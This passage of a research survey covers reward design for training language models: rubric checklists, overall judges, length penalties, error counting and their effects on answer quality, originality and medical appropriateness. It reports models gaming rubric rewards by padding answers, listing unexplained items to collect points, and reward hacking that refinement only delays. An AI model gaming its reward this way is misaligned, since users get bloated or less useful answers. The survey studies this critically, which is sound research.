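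In one example, the rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide gives nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid gets the same nine points. A new criterion could penalize the remark, and some of the criteria the method produced do warn against "over-enumeration".

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several kinds of reward and tested the results on AlpacaEval, with and without the correction for length.

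| Reward | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Overall mark from a judge | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Fixed checklist written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Fixed checklist plus general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Checklist updated by comparison with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Checklist updated by comparison with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% |

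Answers seem to have grown longer in both ways here. Training on an overall mark raised the uncorrected win rate by 12 points and training on a fixed checklist raised it by 16, but neither improved the corrected rate. The updated checklists added 24 or 25 points before the correction and only 2 or 3 after it. Those small gains suggest somewhat better content. However, the gap between the uncorrected and corrected rates is widest for the updated checklists, and one would expect the opposite if they had removed padding.

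The instructions for writing new criteria may help explain this. They ask for positive weights and for criteria based on something in one of the two answers. A criterion that discourages excess can still have a positive weight, but the easiest difference to turn into a criterion is something only one answer mentions, and adding it makes the list longer. The much simpler method of adding the same general requirements to every list nearly matched the updated checklists once length was taken into account.

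### Charging for length

HealthBench Professional changes the score instead of the criteria. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives its formula. If s is the ordinary score as a fraction and ℓ is the answer's length in characters, the adjusted score is

s − c(ℓ − 2000).

With c at 0.0000294, an answer loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains points at the same rate for being shorter than that. To make a similar adjustment, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated how much length raised models' scores by prompting them for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same questions.

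Adjusting for length can change how good a model looks. *MeditronFO* (2026) fine-tuned the open model Apertus-70B on medical material, which raised its HealthBench score by 10.0 points and lengthened its answers by 1,810 characters. After the adjustment, the gain was 4.6 points. *KMed-31B Technical Report* uses a larger value of c, 0.0000784, for a harder set of HealthBench questions, where KMed-31B scored 25.25 after adjustment and GPT-5.6-sol scored 41.21. Their reported average lengths, about 4,100 and 1,700 characters, imply unadjusted scores of about 42 and 39, so the adjustment reversed their order.

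This kind of adjustment penalizes padding and useful detail equally. It also leaves models with an incentive to collect checklist items. At the smaller value of c, meeting a criterion worth 10% of the available points offsets the penalty on about 3,400 additional characters.

Used as a training reward, the adjusted score could also teach a model to write too little. A blank answer scores zero before adjustment, but the formula would raise it to 5.9 points with the smaller value of c and 15.7 with the larger. On the harder questions, the original Apertus-70B scored 12.1 before adjustment with answers of 3,371 characters. The larger value would lower that to about 1.4, far below the score for a blank answer. Anyone training with this formula would at least have to remove the bonus for answers below 2,000 characters.

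Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty in training, with poor results. On two of their three sets of preferences, the reward failed to rise. On the third, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but simulated raters preferred the penalized model's answers to the normally trained model's only 44% of the time. Balancing the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones also worked poorly. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so its predictions had depended mostly on length.

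The rescaled rewards in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* did much better, and they come closest to removing padding instead of merely shortening answers. During training, the model's answers grew, then shrank once their quality had levelled off, as one would expect if the model first found useful material and later cut what was unnecessary. But an automatic benchmark measured quality, and the experiment used an overall reward. With a checklist, much of the extra text earns points by meeting criteria, so cutting it would lower the score even where a reader would not miss it.

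## Originality and hard attempts once an answer has no errors

An error counter gives all error-free answers the same score, so the best of them gets no extra reward, even if it contains an unexpected idea or succeeds in a difficult form.

### What a tie among the best answers costs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out which grading mistakes do the most harm in training. They rank the starting model's answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and consider the ideal policy under a KL penalty. If the reward equals the true rank and the penalty's coefficient β is 0.1, the best tenth of the answers get 63% of the ideal policy's probability. Mistakes in grading bad answers hardly matter, because the policy almost never produces those answers.

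If the grader ranks the best tenth of answers in reverse order, the average rank of the trained policy's answers falls only from 0.90 to 0.89 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, where the policy can move further from its starting point, the average falls from 0.99 to 0.91. Reversing the worst tenth has almost no effect in either case. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that training with a grader who ranks only the best 10% correctly can get close to the best possible result at moderate KL.

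An error counter ties the best answers rather than reversing their order, and training on its scores leaves the odds of tied answers relative to one another unchanged. If half of the starting model's answers contain no errors, training can at most make the policy write only those. On a scale from 0 for the starting model's worst answer to 1 for its best, the policy's average rank then cannot exceed 0.75, even if every error-free answer is better than every faulty one. If 90% of the starting answers are free of errors, the limit is 0.55, barely above the 0.5 average without training.

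### Writing criteria by comparing strong answers

A checklist similarly can't distinguish between answers that all meet every item. To address this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, then showed it two strong answers and asked for criteria that would tell them apart. In a longer version, GPT-4.1 repeated this with the two answers that scored highest under the revised rubric. In one medical example, two strong answers tied until a new criterion required the answer to mention that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

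They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics. The first two columns of figures show how often the trained model's answers beat those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model. The last column shows how often the rubric and an overall judge ranked two strong answers in the same order.

| How GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric | Wins, general prompts | Wins, medical prompts | Agreement on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
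| From the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 40.3% |
| One pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 42.2% |
| One pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 45.8% |
| Four pairs of great answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 49.2% |
| Four pairs of great answers from varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 47.9% |

The agreement figures count ties as wrong, so 40.3% is not necessarily worse than chance. On pairs of weaker answers, the same initial rubrics agreed with the judge 66.2% of the time.

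GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the contests, so part of the gain may reflect a closer fit to its own preferences. But the HealthBench score, which uses physicians' criteria, also rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones. Refinement delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In medicine, the win rate began to fall after about 60 training steps with the initial rubrics and after about 160 with the most refined ones.

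The quality of the compared answers also affected what kind of criteria GPT-4.1 wrote. Pairs of good answers accounted for 56.5% of the refinements that added penalties or prohibitions, while pairs of great answers accounted for 55.9% of those that split a complex criterion into parts. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that penalties are most useful while answers still contain obvious errors.

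Other methods detect criteria that no longer distinguish between answers. *RARE* (2026) replaces them during training. *RuACT* (2026) keeps the old criterion and adds up to three finer ones that some of the current answers meet and others miss. The old and new criteria share the original weight, so the topic's total weight stays the same. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tries to prevent the problem by telling the model that writes the rubric to choose criteria that can distinguish between acceptable answers.

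*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) changes the scoring instead. Its method, borrowed from exam statistics, estimates each criterion's difficulty and then finds the level of quality that best explains which criteria an answer met. Two answers that each meet six of ten criteria can therefore get different rewards. With one training run for each method, a small model trained this way met a share of hard and very hard criteria 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points higher than with an ordinary weighted sum.

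Under this method, however, an ambitious answer with one careless slip can still score lower than a plainer one. If all the criteria separate good answers from bad ones equally sharply, missing an easy criterion lowers a strong answer's estimated quality more than missing a hard one, because a strong answer is more likely to meet the easy one.

### Attempting something difficult

A model can take a risk by guessing a fact, by attempting something difficult, or by departing from convention. The experiments on abstention showed that treating "I don't know" as an error encourages guessing, but guessing a date, for example, is neither difficult nor original.

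Suppose a prompt asks for a poem about winter. The model can write clean free verse every time, or a sonnet that breaks its metre 40% of the time. An error counter gives the free verse a perfect score, so the sonnet does worse on average. A checklist rewards the sonnet only if an item asks for a regular form. An overall judge might give the free verse 6, a clean sonnet 9 and a broken one 5. The sonnet would then average 7.4, so it would be worth attempting. A judge who cared more about polish could favour the free verse.

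The closest evidence from training comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), in which Huang, Zhuang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B once with only instruction-following rubrics and once with only creativity and empathy rubrics. They say that training with the instruction-following rubrics reduced creativity, but the figure they cite is a drop of 2.2 points on a test of emotional intelligence. Training with the creativity and empathy rubrics lowered scores on two instruction-following tests by 5.9 and 6.0 points. The evidence that rewarding expressive writing makes a model worse at following instructions is therefore stronger than the evidence that checking for violations makes it less original.

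Huang and colleagues responded by training in two stages, first on strict constraints and then on open-ended writing. *RLMR* (2025) handles the same conflict by adjusting, within each group of answers, the balance between a score for writing quality and a check of the prompt's constraints.

Trained models leave some of their abilities unused. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write 1.1 million poems in 15 forms. Every model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, but the most common 1% of its rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of the rhymes it wrote. Every model also used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems.

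In a collection of published poems by people, the most common 1% of pairs made up only 12%. The comparison is rough because the collection contains just 1,442 poems, and a larger sample has more rare pairs, which means its top 1% includes more pairs. Matthews and Hamilton didn't compare grading rules, so the repetition could come from any part of the models' training. Their prompts also specified the form of each poem, so the results can't show whether models avoid difficult forms when they have a choice.

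### Overall scores and the loss of variety

The best evidence on departures from convention comes from training on overall scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained two Llama models on 10,000 real chat prompts, using a reward model that gives each answer one score. They asked the models the same questions repeatedly and counted how many answers differed in meaning. The last column gives an Elo rating for creative writing, based on comparisons with other models.

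| Model and reward | Distinct answers | Creative-writing rating |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 5.28 | 636 |
| 8B, overall score | 2.08 | 659 |
| 8B, overall score × diversity | 5.49 | 905 |
| 70B, original | 2.95 | 737 |
| 70B, overall score | 2.31 | 1,261 |
| 70B, overall score × diversity | 4.26 | 1,531 |

Training on the overall score raised both models' quality ratings but made their answers less varied. In the smaller model, the number of distinct answers fell by 61%, while the share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%. The model was mostly expressing the same few ideas in different words, so the loss of variety would not have been visible from wording alone.

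The remedy was to multiply each answer's score by its diversity, the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug", each of those two differs from two of the other three and has a diversity of 2/3. If one of them scores 9, its score drops to 6, below that of a unique joke that scores 7. This restored variety and raised the creative-writing rating further. When Li and colleagues broke the 8B model's rating down by criterion, originality and avoiding clichés were among its greatest strengths.

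Users don't always want more variety. One test prompt was a request for a single shop to try first for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. The retrained model named three different shops in four attempts, but gave reasons each time. *Creative Priming* (2026) lists several other methods that reward both quality and variety. Its own method trains a separate model to write a short primer for a model that stays unchanged.

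Rewards other than overall scores may also reduce a model's variety, since Li and colleagues' method also improved results in competition mathematics, where the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. In theory, pure error counting should reduce variety less once errors are rare, because it gives a conventional answer and an unusual one the same score if neither has errors.

### Whether overall judges prefer the familiar

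An overall judge could reduce originality directly by preferring conventional writing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that human raters favour answers to which an untuned model assigns higher probability, even among equally correct answers. A reward model that predicted these raters perfectly would still favour the conventional answer.

Researchers disagree about how much of the narrowing comes from training on preferences. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) both cite studies in which models trained on preferences produced less varied output than models trained only to imitate examples. But Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that most of the narrowing can happen earlier, while models learn to imitate examples. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter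 models through training and measured how well a model from the other family could predict their short stories. The stories became 7% to 25% less surprising, and nearly all of that drop came before any grader was involved.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also used the models as judges. When asked which of two stories was better, the trained judges favoured the more predictable story hardly more than the untrained ones did. The data rule out an increase of more than about three percentage points on an average pair. But when asked which story was more *creative*, the trained judges could not reliably tell a story from the same words in scrambled order, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. If judges this small are simply asked to score creativity, they could reward nonsense.

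Many graders may be unable to recognize originality. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance, collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts, matched for correctness and length, that people rated differently for creativity and style. Four ordinary reward models chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, and 14 language models acting as judges did so 53.9% of the time. The paper concludes that current preference training mainly teaches reward models to detect errors.

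One of the four reward models was built for mathematics, and its English results match another model's in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying mistake. Leaving out one of the two sets of English results raises the average only to 53.5%. Reward models that reason before they score did better. The best reached 81.8% in English, although the three tested averaged only about 65% across English and Chinese. If the weaker graders are typical, many overall scores stop separating better answers from worse ones once there are no errors, much as an error count does. They rank error-free answers almost at random instead of tying them, and GRPO then reinforces the ones that scored higher by chance.

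### Creative writing trained on criteria

Huang and colleagues tried to reward originality through the rubric. They instructed their judge to score answers from 1 to 5 on broad qualities, such as emotional authenticity and the value of the ideas, and to penalize anything formulaic. They also stretched the differences between high scores, which addresses the ceiling directly, but did not test that step separately. The final model's score on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 77.8 to 81.9. They report no measure of variety.

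One sample answer from the trained model suggests that a rule against clichés is hard to enforce. The rubric called for plain sentences and understated emotion, but when the model was asked about the time it had felt most alive, it described a solo trek in the Alps on which its body was "a symphony of ache" and snowflakes "danced like tiny stars".

Additive checklists seem to help less with creative writing than with other tasks. In Hou, Liu and colleagues' *RISE-RL* (2026), ordinary checklist training improved Qwen3-14B's results in chat, medicine and science but left its creative-writing score at about 65, where it had started. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, it made coherence and style worse. Checklists can also reward a template. *Rubric Dropout* points out that opening every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy an item about organization whatever the content.

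Another obstacle to hard attempts is that GRPO can't reinforce something the policy never tries. Early in training, Hou and colleagues' method finds important criteria that most answers miss and adds them to the prompt as hints. It keeps the hinted answers that score above the unhinted average on the full checklist and trains the model to write them without the hints. This raised the 14B model's creative-writing score to 71.0.

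They also had a judge compare sets of six answers to the same prompt to measure variety in the 4B model, and report a gain of 5.8% over the original model. This gain is small. If the original model scored near the midpoint, it amounts to about 0.17 on a scale where 1 means "slightly more diverse".

Their examples also show how hard it can be to tell an error from an invention. When asked for a scene about a gladiator and his favourite weapon, the checklist-trained model gave him a serrated sword called a "Cleitophoros", inherited from his dead brother. The weapon appears to be made up. A fact-checker would deduct points for it, but a reader of fiction might enjoy it or not notice that it was invented.

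### An experiment that would isolate error counting

No study seems to have isolated the effect of error counting on originality. A study could do this by training three copies of the same model on prompts that let the model choose how difficult a task to attempt, such as a poem in any form or an argument for any thesis. One copy would train on deductions for errors, another on an overall mark, and the third on the overall mark minus the same deductions. All three would have the same judge, KL penalty and number of updates.

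The researchers would then compare answers of similar length, counting how often each copy chose a difficult form and how many distinct ideas it produced in repeated attempts. Readers who didn't know which reward each copy had trained on would rate originality. The researchers would also ask each copy for a sonnet, to test whether a copy that no longer writes them unprompted has lost the skill or is only avoiding a difficult form.

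### When one serious error outweighs everything else

The theory in *Chasing the Tail* measures quality by rank, so a fatal mistake about a drug dose counts only as the worst answer in the range, which understates the harm. Suppose a plain, safe answer scores 6 points, a brilliant one scores 10, and a dangerous mistake scores −1,000. Attempting the brilliant answer is then worthwhile only if the chance of a dangerous mistake is below about 0.4%, so a rule that makes the model cautious is useful here.

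A weighted sum may penalize serious failures too lightly. Gunjal and colleagues define an "essential" criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response, but when a program adds up the points, an answer that misses it loses only that item's weight. Huang and colleagues allow a veto, where failing one critical criterion cancels the credit for all the others. They gave zero to answers that flattered the user or praised themselves, and a veto would also suit answers that recommend a dangerous dose.

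Taking risks is more worthwhile when a person will choose among several drafts. If a bold style produces an excellent slogan one time in ten and a useless one otherwise, ten attempts have a 65% chance of including at least one excellent slogan. The reader can discard the useless ones in a few seconds, but a grader who marks each slogan separately and averages the results would train the model to stop writing that way.

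## Experiments that compare the two kinds of grading directly

Researchers can test what a grading rule teaches by training copies of one model on the same prompts and changing only how a judge's opinion becomes a reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues did this for factual accuracy and found that an all-or-nothing rule removed far more false claims than an overall mark did. Other experiments have made similar comparisons for medical advice, science, fiction and images, but most also changed something besides the grading rule, so their results may not be due to the rule alone.

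### An overall mark with and without a list

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They trained one version of the model on a plain overall mark and another on the weighted sum of its scores on the criteria listed for each question. They trained a third on implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the list but gives a single mark.

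Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with the plain mark, it raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond's science questions by up to 7%, both in relative terms. For an earlier version of the study, Scale AI, the company behind it, reports HealthBench scores of 24.9% with the plain mark and 31.9% with implicit aggregation. Gunjal and colleagues found that training with the sum also improved on the untrained model, but they warn that fixed weights can be brittle.

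One of their medical lists shows how adding up points can go wrong. It grades answers to the question of how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man in the first four hours of treatment for severe acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. With the weights from training, the list's seven criteria are worth a total of 5.3 points.

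An answer that recommends the full 780 can still earn 1.0 for applying the formula, 0.7 for using the patient's data, 0.3 for saying that the acidosis is severe and needs caution, and 0.9 for mentioning the risk of overcorrection. That makes 2.9 points, or 55%. A short answer that recommends 150 and explains why a partial dose is safer earns 1.0, 0.7 and 0.9, which makes 2.6 points, or 49%. Adding the points therefore ranks the dangerous answer first. A judge who reads the list and then gives one overall mark can treat the wrong dose as decisive.

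The lists may also have helped by giving the judge extra information, since a language model wrote them from reference answers that the plain judge was not given. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by training on some HealthBench prompts and evaluating on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had besides the prompt and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
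| A list written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A list written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A list written by people | 34.8% |

Reference answers account for only about a third of the 12-point gain from the best lists. In a related test, lists that GPT-4o-mini wrote without reference answers led to a score of 32.7%, so writing criteria down first seems to help even when the model that writes them is no stronger than the judge. However, HealthBench also grades answers against lists, which gives this method an advantage. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which doesn't grade that way.

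The benefit also varied with the judge. In another set of runs, a list raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7% when Qwen-7B-Instruct was the judge, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with the 14-billion-parameter version.

Removing the pitfall criteria, which are meant to catch mistakes, left the score at 37.2%. This is weak evidence about error counting, because the instructions for writing pitfalls suggested opening them with "Does not mention". Many pitfalls therefore describe an omission that another criterion already covers. For example, the only pitfall in the bicarbonate list is failing to mention the risk of overcorrection.

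### The same criteria, combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives cleaner evidence about aggregation, because several of its runs use the same criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub, with three runs for each aggregation rule. A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the trained models' answers to HealthBench questions for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on each conversation's detailed list of criteria, which resembles the lists used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

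| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum of the criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
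| ProRubric (rewritten groups) | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. Shortening answers by 42% recovered almost none of the lost appropriateness, and raising the weights of critical criteria didn't help much either. Replacing the sum with one overall score for the whole list recovered 38% of the loss.

The problem is clearest with the shortest prompts. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the parent from seeking care. The ProRubric model replied with 5,277 characters and met both criteria.

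In these medical comparisons, every version trained by reinforcement learning gave less appropriate answers than the untrained model. The better rules made the decline smaller but did not prevent it. The untrained model had an advantage on this measure because its short answers rarely buried the important advice. However, those answers also missed most of the detailed requirements.

Supervised fine-tuning on the answers supplied with RubricHub, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3. Using a checklist to select training answers is therefore not harmful in itself. Reinforcement learning optimizes the rubric score far more strongly, because it keeps changing the model to raise it.

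### Groups and failure clauses

An answer earns the points for a conjunctive group only if it meets every criterion in the group. In one training prompt, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original list has 32 criteria worth 233 points, including 7 points for describing whiplash or muscle strain. ProRubric divides the list into four groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), explaining possible causes (118), describing the expected tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). An answer no longer earns 7 points for describing whiplash alone, because it has to meet every criterion in the group on causes.

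ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short paragraph that ends with a failure clause, a condition under which the group earns nothing. An answer that presents the accident as non-urgent gets none of the 59 points for recognising the emergency, whatever else it says about urgent care. If the clause were an ordinary deduction, the answer could offset it by meeting other criteria in the same group. The answer can still offset a failed group with points from other groups, because the groups' points are summed.

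Neither the failure clauses nor the rule against partial credit explains most of the improvement. Appropriateness was still 34.5 after the researchers removed most of the failure clauses, and 36.3 when groups could earn partial credit. Putting all the criteria in one group gave 36.9, though coverage fell to 33.5. In all three versions, no single criterion earns points on its own.

The researchers could see part of this difference before training, by editing the untrained model's answers and measuring how each reward changed.

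| Edit to the answer | Sum | Groups | One overall score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Add an unwarranted high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The needless test lowered the overall score by 4.5 points, even though the judge had the same list as before. A judge who gives a single overall score can apparently deduct points for a serious fault that the list's author didn't anticipate. But none of the rules deducted much for deleting the key recommendation, which may help explain why appropriateness fell in every trained model.

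### How far the medical result goes

The pattern held for the larger Qwen3-8B. Its appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5 with the sum, but only to 47.6 with one overall score and 45.8 with ProRubric.

The size of the loss depends on the judge. GPT-5.6-luna gave the untrained 4B model 33.7 and the one trained on the sum 14.4. It gave the models trained on the groups, the overall score and ProRubric 22.4, 21.6 and 20.3 respectively, so the experiment doesn't establish which of these three rules is best. Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, rated the model trained on one overall score almost level with the untrained one (77.8 against 78.0). DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians slightly less well than physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

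Judges that saw no rubric also usually chose the untrained model over the one trained on the sum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in about two thirds of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. Their results differed for the model trained with ProRubric, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose over the untrained model in about two thirds of such pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in only a fifth.

Adding a criterion can help about as much as changing the aggregation. The researchers added one item to every list that required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose to 34.2 with the sum, 43.1 with ProRubric and 44.1 with one overall score. The new item closely resembles what the appropriateness test measures, so the improvement comes partly from training for the test. The improvement still shows that some of the original loss came from a gap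 in the criteria.

A KL penalty worked better with ProRubric than with the sum. At a coefficient of 0.01, the ProRubric model scored 48.0 on appropriateness and kept nearly half of its coverage gain. The model trained on the sum scored 27.9 and lost most of its coverage gain.

### Why training on a sum helped writing

The researchers repeated the comparison in science, dialogue and writing. They scored 200 answers in each field on four general criteria: dealing with the main request first, fitting the user's situation, leaving out useless or repeated material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns of the table show how much the summed reward rose when the researchers edited an untrained model's answer.

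| Field | Score before training | Change with the sum | Change with ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medical criteria often require only that an answer mention a test or condition, so a model can earn points by listing these without explaining them. Science criteria are harder to satisfy this way. For example, naming the relevant law does not satisfy a criterion that asks for a derivation of a particle's threshold energy. In 195 of 300 science answers, naming an item left the reward unchanged.

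In every field, the sum still rewarded relevant material that nobody had requested. The science model's answers became more complete but less focused, and the two judges weighed this differently. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in about 90% of the pairs with a clear winner.

The incentive to add material was just as strong in writing as in dialogue, so it doesn't explain why writing improved. The researchers suggest that a writing model may work additions into the text instead of attaching them at the end, but in a separate test the placement of added material made little difference. Extra detail may also be more useful in a story than in a reply to a worried parent. The rubrics also differed between fields, averaging 7.5 criteria in science, some with negative weights, and 27 to 32 positive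 criteria elsewhere.

One overall score for the whole list helped more in dialogue than in science. In dialogue it beat the sum by 5 to 6 points in each of three runs, close to ProRubric's advantage. In science it led by only 0.5 to 3.2 points, compared with an average of 7.5 for ProRubric. The researchers think a list of demanding criteria may be too much for a judge to consider all at once.

### Counting errors in generated images

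Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) tested error counting more directly in *When Rubrics Fail*. They trained a virtual try-on model, which takes a photograph of a person and generates an image of that person wearing a chosen garment. Many images can be correct because the fabric can fall in different ways, but a short sleeve where the garment has a long one is clearly an error.

GPT-5-mini judged the images and supplied four kinds of reward. The first was an overall score, and the second was a sum of rubric criteria. The third was explicit error counting, in which GPT-5-mini listed the errors with their severity and a program converted the list into a reward. The fourth was implicit error counting, in which GPT-5-mini was told to count errors silently and turn them into scores for five aspects of the image, such as realism and lighting. The reward was the average of those scores.

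The main measure was a weighted count of the errors GPT-5 found, with 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, so lower scores are better. To make the count more consistent, GPT-5 first pooled the errors it had found across several images and then checked each image against the pool.

| Training reward | Garment photographed flat | Garment photographed on a person |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.02 | 5.49 |
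| Explicit error list | 6.03 | 5.72 |
| Sum of rubric criteria | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| Overall score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Implicit error count | 5.31 | 5.20 |

Training on explicit lists of errors didn't help, while implicit counting gave the lowest error count. But it beat training on an overall score by only 0.06 points for one kind of photograph and 0.08 for the other, less than a tenth of a minor error. These differences may be chance, since there were 350 pairs of photographs of each kind and the standard deviations were about 1.5 to 1.7. Part of the lead also came from rescaling the rewards within each group. Without rescaling, the lead for garments photographed on a person was 0.03 points.

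The two prompts were also similar. The judge that gave an overall score had to score the same five aspects first and set the overall score at roughly their average. The judge that counted silently still returned a short list of errors, which the reward ignored. The experiment therefore compared two guided ways of reaching a single score, rather than error counting with an unguided impression.

Evaluating by error count may also favor a method that trains on counting errors. A second judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, ranked the methods in the same order, but it used the same measure. Comparing the generated images with real photographs gave mixed results. On one standard set, implicit counting produced slightly closer matches than the overall score (a distance of 0.047 against 0.049), but on another the overall score did better (0.029 against 0.035).

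Ikezogwo and colleagues also asked people to rank eight images for each of 25 samples. The pooled error count picked people's favourite image 60% of the time, compared with 30% for an overall score or a rubric. All the images came from the model before reinforcement learning, so this small study tested the measure but doesn't show whether people would prefer images from the model trained with implicit counting.

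The rewards also led to different flaws. The model trained on an overall score tended to exaggerate colour and contrast, and the one trained on implicit counting sometimes changed the background. The model trained on the sum of rubric criteria blurred the details of garments, probably because a smooth fabric passes a yes-or-no check more easily than a pattern that might contain mistakes. A model that writes vaguely avoids errors in a similar way, by leaving out details that could be wrong.

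The poor result for the rubric is compatible with the findings of Gunjal and colleagues, whose best method used a list of criteria but did not sum the scores for each item. Ikezogwo and colleagues tested only summed scores, and the model that wrote their criteria had images of the person and the garment but no example of a correct finished image. One of the resulting lists had 37 items, of which 19 were general checks that every image in the group passed.

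### Why error lists make a noisy reward

In one training group of eight images, the chosen garment was a dress with long sheer sleeves. The judge listed no errors for an image without the sleeves, so that image got a perfect reward. Another image had the sleeves but lost points for two smaller faults. Error counts in the group ranged from 0 to 17. Around the fortieth training step, the judge found no errors in about a quarter of all images and as many as 26 in others.

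The conversion formula may also have caused some of the trouble. The main text describes a reward that falls as the weighted errors add up, but an appendix averages their severity. With an average, adding a minor error to a major one would raise the reward. However, the rewards in the dress example fall as the number of errors rises, which fits a sum better. Noise in the lists therefore remains the more likely explanation.

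Error lists for text also vary a great deal between graders. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same texts, while GPT-4o marked 258 and Gemma 3 marked 85. The two people's marks overlapped by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two models' marks overlapped with the first person's by 0.19 and 0.16.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared the error marks of four models with those of people. The overlap was 0.39 to 0.44, not far below the 0.51 between rounds of human marking. But agreement between the human rounds on which passages had no errors was very poor, at 0.10, which is a serious problem for any rule that gives a full score only to error-free answers.

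Graders' marks can have low overlap because each grader finds different real errors in the same text, so the total depends on which errors a grader happens to notice. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, researchers checked a sample of marks without knowing who had made them. They judged 45.3% of the human marks correct, about the same as for the models. The models' correct marks had only a 24% overlap with people's marks by a strict measure and 51% by a looser one.

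Suppose one answer has four errors and another has five, and the judge's count for each varies randomly around the true number with a standard deviation of three. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, the judge ranks the better answer first only about 59% of the time. With a standard deviation of one, that rises to 76%. Random mistakes like these mostly slow training, because they cancel out over many prompts. Mistakes in a consistent direction do more harm. For example, training will not discourage subtle errors if the judge usually overlooks them.

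Explicit error lists can still work when the judge has something to compare the answer with. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, the judge compares each image description with a reference description. Every run used the same 10,000 images and training settings. One version of the reward starts at 1 and subtracts the weighted error total divided by its maximum possible value. If the model's description differs from the reference on ten points and has the most serious kind of error on two of them, its reward is 0.8.

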